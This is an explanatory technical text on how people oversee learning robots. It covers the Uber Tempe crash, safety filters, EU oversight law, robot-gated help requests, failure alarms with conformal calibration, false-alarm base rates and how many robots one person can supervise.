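The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why better machines can leave people with a harder job. Engineers automate a process because they think people are unreliable, then ask those people to monitor the automation and handle whatever the engineers could not automate. These remaining tasks tend to be difficult, and the operator gets little practice at them. The operator also has to know what the process has been doing, which takes time to work out after a period of inattention. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a growing fault until it no longer can, so the operator first sees the problem when it is already serious.

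Learning robots fit this description closely, because operators get out of practice as interventions become rare, and the practice they have had was with earlier versions of the policy. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the most investment in operator training. For learning robots, that training could mean rehearsing takeovers on staged failures, with soft or worthless objects in place of fragile ones.

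### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

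The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. At 1.2 seconds before impact it detected that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency action to avoid braking for false alarms. The car warned the operator 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had been looking down until about a second before impact. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked after the impact.

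The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour, or 19 metres per second. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before it would have reached Herzberg to stop short of her. The software recognised the danger and the operator looked up too late for braking alone to stop the car in time, although braking could still have made the impact less severe. The Safety Board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid or mitigate the crash.

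The Safety Board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and supervisors rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators. Uber also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. With that braking off and a one-second pause in its software, Uber was relying almost entirely on one person's attention.

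### Slowing the robot down

Since people can't become much faster, the obvious remedy is to give them more time. Solving the timing condition for speed gives the fastest approach that an overseer with delay $d$ can still interrupt:

$$v_{\max}=-ad+\sqrt{a^2d^2+2aD}.$$

| Overseer's delay | Fastest safe approach at 0.3 m |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.42 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.26 m/s |
| 2.72 s (average driver) | 0.11 m/s |
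| 5.3 s (slowest 1 in 20, by the rough calculation above) | 0.06 m/s |

The limit depends on distance, so the arm can move faster where there is nothing to hit. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, similarly caps the speed of the robot's tool at 0.25 metres per second when a person inside the safety fence is guiding the robot with a hand-held controller. The formula allows that speed when the overseer's delay is about a second and the arm has 0.3 metres of clear space.

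Slowing the robot's motion makes learning take longer. At a fifth of the speed, the memory-card policy's 53 minutes of movement would become 4.4 hours if the robot needed as many attempts as before, and the overseer would have to stay alert for all of it. The learning algorithm also has to change. A successful attempt that took 48 steps now takes 240. With a discount factor of 0.97 per step, this reduces the discounted reward for success at the start of the attempt from 0.23 to 0.0007, so the critic's estimates barely differ between attempts that will succeed and attempts that won't. Raising the discount factor to about 0.994 restores the original value.

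Some tasks can't be done slowly. In HIL-SERL's pan-flipping task, the object has to leave the pan and turn over in the air. If the arm throws it half as fast and with half the spin, it stays up half as long and turns a quarter as far. Parts that slide smoothly past each other at one speed may also stick and jerk at a lower one. A policy trained at low speed might therefore fail at full speed, and someone would still have to supervise the faster robot.

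Limits on force and energy make contact less harmful, whether or not anyone is watching. An arm moving at a fifth of the speed has a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy, and a force cap like the memory-card robot's limits how hard the arm can push. But a force gentle enough for a person's hand may be too weak to push a stiff connector all the way in. Force limits also don't stop a robot from spilling water or letting go of a glass.

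### Software that overrides the robot

Because a safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motors, it doesn't have to wait for a person to react. One common design uses a **control barrier function** $h(x)$, which is positive when the state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

$$\dot h(x)\ \ge\ -\alpha\,h(x),$$

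where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ sets how fast the robot may approach the edge. For the arm, $h$ can be the distance $D$ to the obstacle. The distance shrinks at speed $v$, so the rule becomes $v\le\alpha D$. With $\alpha=1$ per second, the arm may approach at 0.3 metres per second when it is 0.3 metres away and at 0.1 when it is 0.1 metres away. It keeps slowing down and never touches the obstacle. If the policy was going to move more slowly than that, the filter leaves it alone.

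The filter protects only against hazards that someone has described and the robot can measure. If a distance sensor misses a wine glass, the filter cannot stop the robot from hitting it. Filters that learn to recognise danger from camera images need no such description, but they can be too lax or too strict.

Filters can also interfere with learning. Suppose the policy commands a fast movement towards an obstacle, the filter slows the robot down, and the software records the original command. The critic then learns that moving fast towards the obstacle is harmless, and the policy becomes dangerous on any robot without the filter. Recording the command the robot carried out avoids this error, although the policy still gets no experience of what the filter prevented.

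The overseer sees only smooth and careful motion. Like Bainbridge's compensating controller, the filter may be correcting the policy constantly, and nobody will know until the filter meets a hazard it can't handle. A simple precaution is to display and count the corrections. If the count rises during training, the policy is probably getting worse, even though the robot's movements still look safe.

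### Stopping by default

A robot can also be set up to stop unless a person lets it continue. Industrial robots have long had an enabling switch on their hand-held controllers, and the robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position. If the operator lets go or clenches it in alarm, the robot stops, so an overseer who falls asleep will probably stop it too. But the switch responds only to grip, and the operator in Tempe could have held one while watching her phone.

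A robot can stop by default only if standing still is safe. A drone has to stay in the air, a car that halts on a motorway may get hit from behind, and a walking robot that freezes mid-step falls over. An arm that loses power may drop what it is holding. These robots need a fallback manoeuvre, such as landing, pulling over or kneeling, which takes longer than braking and may go wrong. In the timing condition, the time for the whole manoeuvre replaces the braking time, so the overseer has less time to react than with a robot that can just stop.

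### What European law requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, contains rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", which would include a robot that keeps learning after its sale. According to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, it applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the EU's 2006 directive on machinery remains in force. Several of the new requirements concern learning directly:

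- The control system must keep the robot within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the robot at all times to keep it safe.
- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this includes the learning phase.
- Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety-related decisions, and these records have to remain available for a year.
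- Where relevant, the robot must communicate to its operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

Under these rules, a policy may change as long as the change can't create a hazard. A manufacturer could hardly show this by testing each version of a neural network that updates every few seconds. The practical solution is probably to put fixed limits on speed, force and workspace in a part of the system that doesn't learn, like the memory-card robot's force cap.

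The European Union also tells designers of all machinery to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" as far as they can, which fits Mackworth's results. A lost network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Most machines need an emergency stop, but the regulation calls it "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". Machines are exempt if an emergency stop would not reduce the risk, for instance because it would not stop them any faster. A manufacturer that relied mainly on an overseer's stop button for protection would therefore have difficulty complying.

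If machine learning performs the safety function itself, an outside body has to assess it. The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists safety components with self-evolving behaviour among six categories that require outside assessment, so a safety filter that keeps learning would probably need it. The regulation doesn't cover road vehicles or machinery specially built for research and temporary use in laboratories. This exempts some experimental robots, but it is less clear that it exempts an ordinary commercial arm used in a laboratory.

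Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight more directly, requiring providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the machine. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar. Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation sets a minimum time for any of this, so an overseer might have all these abilities and still be unable to save an arm that allows only 0.35 seconds to intervene.

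Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved machinery to a part of the Act under which only a few provisions apply. The European Union did this to avoid overlapping rules. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those for high-risk AI, including human oversight, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, a learning robot arm on the European market will be subject to the Machinery Regulation but not to any equivalent of Article 14. The required additions do not cover Article 26, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

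Article 14 applies to high-risk AI outside machinery from 2 December 2027 if the system's use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 if the system is part of certain other regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable that was updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. Only one standard, on quality management, had been published by then.

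## Robots that ask for help and alarms that predict failure

People are poor at watching for rare events, so an obvious remedy is to have software watch instead. A robot-gated system hands control to the person when it estimates that the robot needs help. A failure alarm is separate software that monitors the robot's cameras or its policy and warns the person when the current attempt looks likely to fail. Both calculate a score at every step and compare it with a threshold. A well-chosen threshold lets the person do something else most of the time, but with a poorly chosen one, the robot may fail while nobody is watching.

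### How ThriftyDAgger decides when to ask

Hoque and colleagues designed ThriftyDAgger around the cost of interrupting someone. They define the burden on the person in one episode as

$$B=C\,(L+I),$$

where $C$ is the number of times the robot hands over control, $L$ is the number of time steps lost in switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the number of steps the person then steers. If switching costs 50 steps, two interventions of 10 steps each cost 120 steps, while a single one of 20 steps costs 70. A robot should therefore ask rarely and accept help for a while when it does.

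In the main simulated test, a robot arm started from 30 human demonstrations and had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. The software calculates two numbers at every step.

**Novelty** measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The software trains several copies of the policy, each on a different random resample of the human data. The copies output nearly the same action where data are plentiful, but their actions can differ widely where there are none. Novelty is the variance of these actions, averaged over the components of the action.

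**Risk** covers places that are familiar but difficult, such as the last few centimetres before a fork reaches someone's mouth. A further network estimates the discounted probability $\hat Q(s,a)$ that the robot will reach its goal, and

$$\text{Risk}(s,a)=1-\hat Q(s,a).$$

This network learns like a critic, with a reward of 1 at the goal. Hoque and colleagues trust it only in familiar states. In unfamiliar states, the novelty score triggers a request for help whatever the network's output.

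The person chooses the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help, and the software sets the thresholds to match. If that share is 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores for states the robot has already visited. In the ring task, novelty triggered a request at 1.15% of steps and risk at 0.79%. The robot takes control back only when its own action is close to the person's and the risk has fallen below the median. This condition is stricter than the one for asking, which keeps control from switching rapidly between the robot and the person.

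After training with ThriftyDAgger, the robot completed the ring task alone in 73 of 100 trials. HG-DAgger, where the person chose when to step in, reached 57. Two earlier robot-gated methods, which estimate how far the robot's action is from the human's, reached 48 and 24. Removing either novelty or risk from ThriftyDAgger cut its score to 49. However, people steered for about 44 steps per successful training episode with ThriftyDAgger and only 20 with HG-DAgger, so some of the advantage may come from extra human data rather than better timing. On a real surgical robot routing a cable around four pegs, the two methods used similar amounts of human help, and ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 trials, only two more than HG-DAgger.

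The benefit to the person is clearer. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots and played a memory card game when no robot was asking for help. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 insertions on average and the players found 33 pairs of cards. With the better of the two earlier robot-gated methods, the robots completed 5.1 insertions and the players found 21 pairs. With HG-DAgger, people had to watch all three robots and couldn't play, yet the robots completed only 5.1 insertions. Fleet-DAgger later extended robot-gated requests to much larger groups of robots.

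A percentile budget limits the demands on the person's time, but it doesn't measure danger. If today's states resemble yesterday's, the robot asks for help at about the same rate whether or not the top 1% of them are hazardous. A rate of 1% is also high for a robot that acts ten times a second, since it means a request about every ten seconds.

### Thresholds that go stale

A threshold can also become outdated as the policy improves. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows this with two moments from a driving simulator. In one, the car ahead suddenly turns right and a human would take over, but a system that relies on disagreement between copies of the policy doesn't ask for help because the copies still agree. In the other, the policy has learned to handle a curve, but the system asks for help because the copies still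 disagree.

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) tries to learn directly when an expert would intervene. An expert first watches two drives and intervenes at will. The software then trains a network $Q^I(s,a)$ to output −1 for the expert's action, and +1 for the car's current action in the same state if the two differ by more than a set amount. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's, so the scores fall. Training also passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the car can ask for help before it makes a mistake. Without this step, the success rate fell from 82% to 57%.

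Every method was limited to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The AIM policy then succeeded in 82% of test drives, compared with 61% for HG-DAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert itself. The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on what counts as attention. The expert had to watch every step of driving under HG-DAgger, so that method reached its limit after 2,000 steps. Under AIM, only the steps the expert steered counted, so the driving lasted 7,700 steps.

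However, the expert was a neural network, and Cai and colleagues ran no tests with people. Their artificial expert intervened whenever the robot's action differed too much from its own, whereas the people in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues responded more to poor recent progress. The AIM results therefore show that a robot can learn when a simple rule would trigger an intervention. Training the same network on real interventions would be worthwhile, but people intervene late and at inconsistent moments, so a robot that copied them would also ask for help late.

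AIM also has the rationing problem to some extent. Its threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores for the robot's stored states, so if new states resemble the stored ones, about one step in 20 will score above it no matter how good the policy gets.

### Asking after the event and asking before it

Xie and colleagues have the robot ask for help when it is already stuck. A classifier estimates whether the robot can still get back to where it normally starts, and the robot requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person then puts the mug back on the table and answers a few questions about the recording, such as whether the mug was already out of reach at a certain moment. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the software can find the first by repeatedly halving the recording. About 15 answers are enough to label 25,000 steps. Training also gives irreversible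 states a lower value than any the task can produce, which teaches the policy to avoid them.

In two simulated tasks, moving a mug and inserting a peg, the robot needed 80 and 124 resets respectively, or roughly one per 25,000 steps. At ten steps a second, a person would be called about every 42 minutes, which is far less work than watching the robot. The person also gave about 1,000 labels in the first task and 2,100 in the second. But the robot calls for help after the mug has fallen, and its classifier learns which states are irreversible from those the robot has already entered. The method therefore suits objects that can survive a fall, such as wooden blocks and plastic mugs, much better than fragile ones such as wine glasses.

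When an action could cause irreparable harm, the robot has to ask first. Plaut and colleagues prove that this can work in principle, using a model in which a robot can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. As the number of steps $T$ grows, the gap between the robot's performance and the mentor's goes to zero, and so does the share of steps at which the robot asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes the basic rule, which is that the robot carries on if the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and asks otherwise. The mentor's answers are the only feedback, so the robot never needs to experience a catastrophe.

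A robot can be careful and still ask for help less and less often. If it divides a table into 100 squares and asks once in each, its 100 questions make up 10% of the first 1,000 steps but only 0.01% of the first million. A longer run needs smaller squares to keep the total risk down, but the number of squares can grow more slowly than the number of steps.

A robot's state has more than two dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten gives 1,000 cells in three dimensions and $10^{20}$ in 20, which is more than any mentor could answer for. The robot would need a compact description of the scene in which nearby states are similarly dangerous. Raw camera images don't have this property, because a full glass and an empty one look nearly the same but only the full one can spill.

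### Erratic robots and stuck robots

Most failure alarms monitor the robot for symptoms, without asking a mentor. *Sentinel*, the alarm in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), monitors for two symptoms.

The first symptom is erratic behaviour. Many recent policies plan a short sequence of future actions, called a chunk, carry out the first few and then plan again. Consecutive chunks overlap, so there are two plans for the same moments. Because these policies choose at random among possible actions, Sentinel compares the distributions of plans rather than single plans. A large change from one chunk to the next suggests that the policy is failing.

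A robot can also fail while behaving consistently, for example by pressing a plug steadily against the wrong part of a wall. To catch such failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, to judge whether the robot is making progress. Lack of progress is also roughly what human overseers notice. Sentinel's designers point out that the two categories may not cover all failures, that detection isn't guaranteed, and that Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) repeats all three limitations.

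Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found a weakness in the test for erratic behaviour. A robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may change its plan at the moment of choosing, even when nothing is wrong. Their alarm, FIPER, handles this better because it measures uncertainty by entropy. If the policy generates 30 plans, 15 going left and 15 going right, the plans are far apart but fall into two tight groups, and the entropy is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. If the 30 plans are scattered evenly over ten directions, the entropy is $\ln 10\approx 2.30$, which indicates much more uncertainty about what to do.

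FIPER combines this with a test for unfamiliar images. One network with fixed random weights turns the policy's internal description of an image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce those numbers on successful attempts. The size of the second network's error is the score, which is high when the scene is unlike anything in those attempts. FIPER adds up both scores over the most recent steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high. It needs no examples of failure, which is an advantage when failures cause damage.

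Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair. They deliberately altered many of the scenes to provoke failures. The results depend heavily on how one sets the threshold:

| FIPER setting | Failures caught | Successes with a false alarm | Average time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, sensitive threshold that varies over time | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through |
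| Both scores high, cautious threshold that varies over time | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores high, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either score high, constant threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The times are fractions of the longest possible attempt. No setting does well on all three measures. The main results use the setting in the first row, where more than a third of successful attempts set off an alarm.

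### Checking an action before the robot takes it

An alarm that checks only the current scene may miss a mistake the robot is about to make, so *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what will happen next. One network, trained on successful and failed attempts, estimates from the camera images how much the current scene looks like a failure. A second network uses the actions the policy has just proposed to predict the first network's description of the scene after the robot carries them out. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted scene looks enough like a failure.

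The forecast uses the proposed actions. Replacing them with actions from another attempt at the same task lowered the predictor's balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing scores 0.5. In four simulated settings, the complete alarm averaged 0.80 and first went off 41% of the way through failed attempts on average, counting missed failures as 100%. On a real two-armed robot, it scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates, with 40 test attempts per task.

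ReAP's alarms came slightly later when it forecast 20 or 30 steps ahead instead of 10, probably because errors build up. For a robot that acts ten times a second, 10 steps are only one second, while drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over, so the forecast alone doesn't give a person enough time. ReAP could still warn earlier if the trouble starts gradually.

### How early is an early warning?

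An overseer needs enough time to step in between the alarm and the moment when the failure can no longer be prevented, and none of the scores above measures that time. An alarm 30% of the way through a ten-second attempt comes seven seconds before the attempt would time out, but the robot may have knocked the glass over after two seconds, one second before the alarm.

*FailureSpot* (2026) compares the time of the alarm with the time of the robot's mistake. Existing datasets don't mark when the robot first clearly goes wrong, for instance by missing the object or getting stuck, so the paper adds these marks to recordings by hand, frame by frame.

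Attempts that differ in length create a more basic problem. Robots usually stop when they succeed and keep going until time runs out when they fail, so an alarm can score well just by tracking elapsed time. *EgoOddball* (2026) describes a study in which a count of the chunks a robot had carried out separated failures from successes perfectly. One progress monitor's score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance, in a control that tested the monitors on early evidence. Römer and colleagues noticed something similar when they added up Sentinel's measure of erratic behaviour over the whole attempt. Accuracy could improve, but mostly because failed attempts were longer, and the alarms came much later. Elapsed time is still legitimate evidence that a robot is stuck, but it comes too late to prevent the robot from breaking a glass.

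### Calibrating the threshold

Alarm designers often set thresholds by **conformal calibration**, which uses successful attempts to limit the rate of false alarms. The simplest version appears in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026). Run the policy, keep $n$ successful episodes and write down the highest score $M_i$ that each one reached. The threshold $\gamma$ is a high percentile of these maxima. To get an exact guarantee, sort them from lowest to highest and take

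$$\gamma=M_{(k)},\qquad k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\delta)\rceil,$$

where $M_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest and $\delta$ is the false-alarm rate one is willing to accept. For a new successful episode with maximum score $M_{n+1}$,

$$\Pr(M_{n+1}>\gamma)\le\delta.$$

The proof assumes that the new episode comes from the same process as the old ones. Its maximum is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking, and at most a fraction $\delta$ of those places lie above the $k$-th.

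With 50 successful episodes and $\delta=5\%$, $k$ is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest maximum. With 10 episodes, $k$ would be 11, but there are only 10 maximums to choose from. Ten episodes can't guarantee a false-alarm rate below 1 in 11, or about 9%. Römer and colleagues used ten successful episodes for each of their real tasks and aimed for rates between 1% and 10%, so most of their targets for those tasks were stricter than the data could guarantee. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) takes the percentile without the correction from $n$ to $n+1$, and so describes its false-alarm rate as approximate.

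The guarantee covers only false alarms, so an alarm that never goes off satisfies it. To guarantee that an alarm catches 90% of failures, people would need a representative sample of failures, which they want to avoid causing.

The guarantee also depends on **exchangeability**, which means that the old and new episodes could be shuffled without changing their joint probability. Without it, false alarms can exceed the target rate, as they did in FIPER's results. The constant threshold and the more cautious varying one both have the guarantee, and their targets averaged 5.5%, but they raised false alarms in 13% and 16% of successful attempts. Many of those attempts took place in altered scenes, which the calibration episodes didn't represent. The sensitive threshold used for the headline results doesn't have the guarantee.

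### Calibrating for a robot that keeps changing

Online learning breaks exchangeability because the calibration episodes come from an earlier policy. If a robot learns a faster way to insert a plug, its successful attempts look unfamiliar and false alarms become more common. An update can also make the robot confidently wrong, in which case its plans agree with each other, the entropy drops, and the alarm does not go off. If the score comes from inside the policy network, as FIPER's does, an update can even change what a given score means.

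Fresh calibration data is hard to collect because the policy keeps changing. Gu and colleagues release a new policy after every five successful episodes, so 50 successes collected for calibration come from ten different policies.

Nobody in these studies calibrated an alarm on a policy and then let the policy keep learning. The nearest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained and calibrated ReAP on one policy and used it on another. The policies were OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, which are both general-purpose and follow written instructions. Moving the alarm from OpenVLA to $\pi_0$ gave a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.87 for an alarm made for $\pi_0$. Moving it the other way gave 0.68 instead of 0.77. Two versions of the same policy a few minutes apart should differ much less than OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ do, so an alarm probably loses little accuracy after one update, but it may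 lose more after hours of updates.

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare the alarm for change. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the robot again, and include these attempts when training and calibrating the alarm. The policy stays frozen. They report F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct. With $\pi_0$ on a real arm, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, averaged over nine sensitivity settings. But raising an alarm on every attempt would have scored 0.73, since more than half of the attempts failed, and SAFECAST stayed below that even at its most sensitive setting. With a variant of the same policy, SAFECAST scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for raising an alarm on every attempt.

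Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may fail under changes they didn't include. It also prepares for changes in the surroundings, whereas in online learning the robot's own policy changes. The cleaner solution is to calibrate on a frozen checkpoint and run only that checkpoint until the next calibration. A simpler one is to raise the threshold a little after each false alarm and lower it slightly after each success without an alarm. This can keep the long-run false-alarm rate near its target even as the policy changes, but it doesn't ensure that the alarm catches failures.

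### Nine true alarms and fifty false ones

Suppose a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes. Its alarm catches 90% of failures and goes off in 5% of successful episodes, which is better than any FIPER setting in the table. The overseer then gets 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones, because there are 990 successes to go wrong on. If $p$ is the failure rate, $q$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

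$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.01\times0.9}{0.01\times0.9+0.99\times0.05}\approx 15\%.$$

With the same alarm, this share falls as the robot improves:

| Failures per 1,000 episodes | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 2% |

A learning robot moves down this table during training as its failures become rarer. At the start, most alarms are worth answering. A few hours later, nearly all of them are false, though the alarm is no worse than before. At the setting used for FIPER's main results, 10 failures in 1,000 episodes would mean about 9 true alarms and 347 false ones. There would probably be fewer false alarms in ordinary conditions, since Römer and colleagues deliberately altered their scenes.

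None of these alarm studies measured how false alarms would affect the overseer's trust. Liu and colleagues only logged ReAP's alarms while the real robot carried on. But someone who has answered 20 alarms and found nothing wrong in 17 cases has good reason to answer the next one more slowly, and a slow answer may be useless. Engineers can also respond to false alarms by adding a delay, as Uber did with its one-second pause before emergency braking.

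The damage depends on what the person has to do when an alarm goes off. At 30 seconds an episode, 1,000 episodes take a little over eight hours, with an alarm every eight or nine minutes. If each alarm requires a ten-second look at a screen, that adds up to ten minutes of work in a day, which is a small burden. If each requires grabbing the controls within a second, people will soon stop trying. So if the robot can stop safely, it should stop when the alarm goes off and wait for someone to look. False alarms then mostly waste robot time. They may still get the person into the habit of pressing "continue" without looking, which is a good reason to show what set off the alarm.

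Only one of the roughly 940 episodes without an alarm is a failure, so the chance of failure drops from 1% to about 0.1% when the alarm stays silent. An overseer can reasonably look away during these episodes, but will then almost certainly miss that one failure.

If 10 of every 1,000 episodes fail, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%, with no loss of detection, for half of the alarms to be true. Conformal calibration needs at least 109 successful episodes to guarantee a rate that low. Collecting that many is feasible for a frozen policy but awkward for one that changes every five successes.

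### Can a robot tell when it needs help?

The main objection to these methods is that a robot has to detect that it may be wrong before it can ask for help. A policy that is wrong but confident won't ask, which makes it more dangerous than one that is wrong and uncertain, which will. Copies of a policy trained on the same demonstrations share the same gaps, so if none of the demonstrations includes a transparent glass, all of the copies may output the same motion straight through it. A learned estimate of success, like any critic, can also be too high for untried actions.

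Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, test the objection broadly. In their benchmark, a policy called the novice masters one set of tasks and then faces unfamiliar versions, where it can hand control to an expert at any step and take it back later. Each step the expert takes carries a penalty. The rule for handing over control has to be ready before the novice meets the expert, so the researchers prepare it using the novice in the expert's role and a deliberately undertrained policy in the novice's role.

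They compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and tabletop manipulation. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a frequency chosen during the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. This is a poor result for confidence scores, because a random rule uses no information about the situation.

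Danesh and colleagues also trained handover rules with access to the real expert and the real test tasks, and these did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 of the 19, rules given the raw scene did better than rules given only the novice's internal calculations or output probabilities. They conclude that a policy trained only to work alone doesn't acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. So the objection is right about looking inside the policy for signs of ignorance, but the scene often contains enough information to tell when help is worth having, and a separate network can learn to use that information if it practises with the expert.

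A robot that learns under supervision gets practice at deciding when to ask for help, since every intervention is an example of when help was worth having. Danesh and colleagues suggest such training for systems that keep adapting during use. However, their experts were programs, which didn't have the delays and inconsistencies of people. A person also has to watch the robot during this practice and decide when it needs help for a while before the robot can take over that job.

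Trial-and-error learning makes it harder to decide when a robot should ask for help, because exploring means deliberately entering unfamiliar states. A robot that asks whenever something is new will constantly interrupt its own learning, but if it learns to ignore novelty, it loses its main warning sign. ThriftyDAgger avoids this conflict by learning only from human actions, and Hoque and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to ask only when a state is both unfamiliar and close to something breakable, though someone must then tell it what is breakable.

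Some faults don't show up in any of these scores, as with the earlier example of the robot that clears the table by tipping the plates into the bin. After enough practice, the scene is familiar, the sampled plans agree, and the estimated chance of success is close to 1 because the reward counts an empty table as success. The robot therefore doesn't ask for help. An alarm trained on failed attempts would help only if a person had already seen the plates go into the bin and marked the attempt as a failure.

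## How many learning robots one person can supervise

A robot that reliably calls for help frees its overseer to look after other robots in the meantime. **Fan-out** is the number of robots one person can supervise at once without loss of performance. It depends on the **neglect time** $T_n$, which is how long a robot can safely work without attention, and the **interaction time** $T_i$, which is how long a person needs to help it. While one robot works alone, the person has time to help $T_n/T_i$ others, so

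$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{T_n}{T_i}+1.$$

If a robot works safely for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, one person can supervise ten such robots. Interaction time includes the time the person needs to work out what has gone wrong. If that adds 30 seconds to each call, the number drops from ten to seven.

### When calls overlap

One person can keep up with ten robots only if the calls arrive in turn, one every minute. Real robots need help at irregular intervals, and some problems take longer to fix than others. The table assumes that the intervals and the repair times vary randomly around the same averages, following exponential distributions (many short times and a few long ones).

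| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10% | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 48% | 39% | 31 seconds |
| 7 | 64% | 56% | 58 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 78% | 2 minutes |

With ten robots, the average call waits twice as long as the help takes, and about 7.5 robots are working at any moment instead of nine. The person is still idle 17% of the time, because calls bunch together and leave gaps.

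A robot that can stop safely loses only time while it waits for help. If a late answer means a broken glass, even two robots may be too many for one person, since one request in ten comes while the person is busy with the other robot. Robots that can't wait need either a person each or a much longer neglect time, which is how long a robot can work without attention.

Robots wait much less for help when a group of people shares responsibility for all of them. Suppose ten people look after 100 robots. If each person answers only their own ten, the average wait is two minutes. Letting anyone answer any robot cuts it to about 36 seconds, because somebody is more likely to be free.

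These figures are also based on the assumption that robots get into trouble independently. In a fleet that shares one learned policy, a bad update reaches every robot at once, and all of them may start calling for help within minutes. A manager who planned staffing around the average call rate would have far too few people.

### Sharing people among a learning fleet

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies how to divide a few people among many robots that all run the same policy. Each person helps one robot at a time, either by steering it or by resetting it after a failure such as a fall. The policy trains on the steering, so a correction given to one robot can improve them all, and the choice of which robot to help also determines what the whole fleet learns.

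At every time step, the software assigns people as follows:

1. It gives each robot a priority score.
2. It keeps each person with their current robot until a minimum time has passed, and for longer if that robot still has high priority.
3. It sends each free person to the highest-scoring robot that has no helper.
4. It leaves robots with a score of zero alone, even if somebody is free.

The minimum time keeps people from switching constantly between robots. The team's proposed scoring method, C.U.R., gives top priority to robots that have failed and need a reset. It then prioritizes robots in unfamiliar states, where several copies of the policy disagree, followed by robots at high risk of failing. Early in training, it ignores failed robots because a robot with a poor policy would soon fail again after a reset. People do more good then by steering the robots that are still running.

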